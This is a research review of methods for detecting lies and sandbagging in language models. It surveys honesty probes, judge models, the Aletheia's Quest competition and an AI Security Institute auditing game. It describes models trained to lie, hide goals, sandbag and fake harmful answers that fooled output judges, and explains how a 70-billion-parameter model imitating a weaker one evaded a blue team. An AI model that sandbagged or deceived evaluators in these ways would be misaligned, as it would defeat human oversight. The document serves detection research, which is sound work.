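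Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, looked for methods that need no labels from the situation being tested. They argue that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers, so a realistic test should not supply such labels. Their work at Anthropic used five settings. In the one closest to strategic dishonesty, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally and wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. In the other four, a model lied under pressure while playing a role, concealed a hidden goal, denied knowing about a coded instruction that it was following, or did badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password.

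The simplest method, quoting a model's statement back to it and asking whether it was false, reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of confession and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised the average to 0.88.

Three of the models had learned in training to lie or underperform, but not to defend their falsehoods in a separate conversation. The password-locked model could pick out its own false maths solutions with an AUROC of 0.87, even without the password. But other training can remove this signal. One of the backdoored models that Asad and colleagues tested rated its false answers almost as highly as its true ones.

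False alarms limit how an evaluator can use these scores. Most of the classifiers flagged around 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary questions, although some of the flagged answers did contain mistakes. At that rate, if one answer in 100 were falsified and the classifier caught every one, about five of every six flagged answers would not have been falsified.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

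Researchers can easily produce labelled falsehoods by telling a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on these lies also catch models that have learned to lie through training. They made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven hidden behaviours. One model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another invents academic citations, and a third does badly at maths in English but not in other languages.

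To make sure these were lies, the researchers kept only answers in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also checked whether the beliefs extended beyond the training examples. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French. On new tasks of this kind, models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built on the older version of Qwen and 78% of the time when built on the newer one.

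Three of the four detectors did not read the reasoning:

- The Apollo probe learned from true and false statements that a model had processed under honest or deceptive instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the moment when the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer, and looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

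The table gives their median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
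| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75). Part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. An evaluator with a few labelled lies of the new kind could therefore recover much of the loss by moving the threshold, without retraining the probe.

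Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the instructions they had used to create the models with a belief about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even on these instructed models, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that it did worse on the trained models because of their training.

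The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the reasoning as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This is partly because the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning did not reveal the belief. The task would be harder for this detector with a model whose reasoning revealed its beliefs less often.

Instructed lies were easier to detect in more capable models. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a model's capability and the detector's balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. The study did not test whether the same is true of trained lies.

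### Lies in different styles

The organisers of Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, also varied the style of the lies. They fine-tuned models from three families to lie tersely, at length or comically, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. One model replied only "False", while another called Somalia "a delicious type of pasta". The models had between 27 and 120 billion parameters.

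Nineteen teams competed on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's activations and token probabilities.

EleutherAI's black-box method used the judge four times for each conversation:

1. The judge sees the question with the reply hidden, and answers it from its own knowledge.
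2. The judge rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis, hedging and filler.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. A single confident false claim is enough to make it deceptive.
4. The judge decides again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for the one listed first.

For the white-box track, the team added the suspect model's own verdict on its reply. The team also used a probe, only when a conversation involved tools and the judge had found no claim to check. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three families.

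| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, text and internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Iris was nearly solved from the start, so Notus is the more informative test. On Notus, EleutherAI's text-only method improved greatly on the baseline judge, and access to the model's internals added little. On the last day, another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI using a fine-tuned model and a single pass, with overall scores of about 0.95 from text and 0.97 with internals.

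These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work on new data. EleutherAI's two researchers tried around 290 detectors in a month and could submit one every half hour for scoring on the same validation sets. The final ranking, based on private data, was still pending when they published their account.

The second step of the method removes most of the features that a surface detector would use. In a competition where some models lied in one word and others at length, the judge did well by ignoring style and checking claims. EleutherAI does not report scores by style, so it is unclear how much the variation hurt detectors that relied on wording.

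A judge that checks claims can make mistakes, and EleutherAI showed how strongly this can affect a test. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired each of these 120 questions with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the questions the model got right and true for the others, so its wording could not show which it was.

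Three judge models still separated the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66–0.76. Qwen 3.5 9B's own ability to answer the question predicted false denials better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions that the judge could answer equally well, no significant signal remained. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a judge that can answer a question can guess that the suspect model can answer it too.

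Like the sandbagging monitor that solved easy questions itself, such a judge can score well even when no surface feature distinguishes decoys from genuine answers. Its score is also weak evidence of how well it would detect decoys on subjects it doesn't know.

### What internal access adds

When no judge knows the right answer, the model's activations might still show that it is falsifying its answer. But probes can fail badly on new data. EleutherAI tested five probes on 28 sets of examples. Each probe did very well on some sets but significantly worse than guessing on at least one, where it gave lies lower suspicion scores than honest answers. An evaluator without labels for the new answers would not know that the scores were reversed. Wang and colleagues abandoned truth probes after poor results in two of their settings.

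The best results for probes come from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. Panfilov and colleagues trained probes on pairs of model responses, one honest and one dishonest, about the same fact. They then applied the probes to answers to ordinary requests and to fake answers to harmful requests, which had fooled judges that read only the output.

| Model | Fake answers flagged | Ordinary answers flagged |
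|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | 99.6% | 4.8% |

However, all the fake answers responded to harmful requests and followed an instruction to deceive, while the ordinary answers did neither. A probe that detected harmful subjects or the instruction, rather than dishonesty, could have produced the same figures.

A test with checkable answers removes both confounds. The researchers used school maths problems rewritten in two versions, one about a harmless subject and one about a harmful subject. They kept the problems that a model solved in the harmless version, then gave it the harmful version with an instruction to answer questions on harmful subjects dishonestly. The model still answered some problems correctly and got others wrong. Both the correct and the wrong answers came from prompts with harmful subjects and the same instruction,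 so a detector could not use either feature to tell them apart.

The next table compares a probe with GPT-5 reading the model's reasoning and answer. F1 combines the detector's precision *P* and its recall *R*, the share of falsified answers caught, into one score:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

| Model | Probe F1 | GPT-5 monitor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
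| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 86.5% |

Many of these figures are imprecise, with margins of error of around 20 points for several of the smaller models. The probe's scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers report results from the model layer that worked best.

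The failures on small models may come from the test answers rather than the detectors. A small model that solves a problem once can easily get a reworded version wrong by accident. If it also tends to ignore the instruction to deceive, most of its new wrong answers are honest errors, which neither a probe nor a monitor should flag.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the probe's direction affects QwQ-32B's answers. By shifting the model's activations along it, they could reduce deliberately wrong answers to 5% or increase them to 96%. They also fine-tuned the model to get harmful maths problems wrong without being instructed to, and the probe still distinguished its false answers from its true ones.

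The probe and the monitor probably did equally well because they had access to the same information. The monitor read the reasoning, in which the model apparently stated its intention to deceive, and the probe averaged its scores over both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers found that the probes gave no meaningful signal for models whose reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers. A decoy-trained model that writes a false value without first reasoning about deception could be just as hard for the probes to detect.

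### A test in which the investigators did not know the answer

Researchers who test a detector often create the falsehoods themselves, so they know what to look for. In an auditing game led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes.

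The red team had given some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages mid-answer. One of the three honest models was a copy, padded to look larger, of a small model the blue team already had for comparison.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended a sandbagging model, Cedar, as the only one fit to deploy.

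The red team trained Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar's wrong answers closely resembled a weaker model's honest errors, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. In an earlier practice game, the red team had used a cruder method, training on the answers of models told to underperform. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in that game from its transcripts and accused no honest ones. Falsified answers seem much harder to recognise when a model learns them from honest errors than when it learns them from deliberate ones.

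The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and the scores stayed high when the researchers accounted for which answers were wrong. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The team had no labelled examples of Cedar's behaviour that could have shown which signals to trust.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a test question and watched for a jump in the score, which would suggest a hidden ability. This correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and one other model as honest, but the team lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagging model. It finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models.

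With more time, the blue team would probably have caught Oak too, because the same training later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged. But honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case. The method also needs a correct solution to copy, so an evaluator with an answer key can use it, but someone who needs the model to supply the answer can't.

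Five models are too few to measure a detection rate. A team guessing by coin toss would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The game shows that a determined opponent can mislead a well-equipped team, but not how often that would happen.

### Which falsehoods make a fair test?

A detector's score on new lies is only as reliable as the labels for those lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception, the kind that most worries safety researchers. In strategic deception, an AI system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

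They compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. An observer can distinguish the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably repeating a habit.

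Many models in these experiments may give false answers without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the user's name is Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Taylor and colleagues likewise wrote that their sandbagging models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging.

Roleplay creates a second difficulty, because a model playing a dishonest character may be following an instruction without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere. Hopkins and colleagues think both problems may affect their data. The model may hold different beliefs while it plays the press officer, in which case their detector learned to recognise a change of context instead of a lie.

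Most of the studies here try to detect statements that a model believes are false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but not sufficient, because someone still has to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing a belief is itself a form of lie detection. A test built from verified lies therefore leaves out any lie that the verification method misses, and those may be the hardest to detect.

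Evaluators need proof of an intent to deceive if they are worried about strategic deception, but not if they only want to find wrong answers or decoys. Smith and colleagues warn that habitual and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. A detector that catches every false answer to Alice could therefore miss planned lies, and one built for planned lies could miss decoys.
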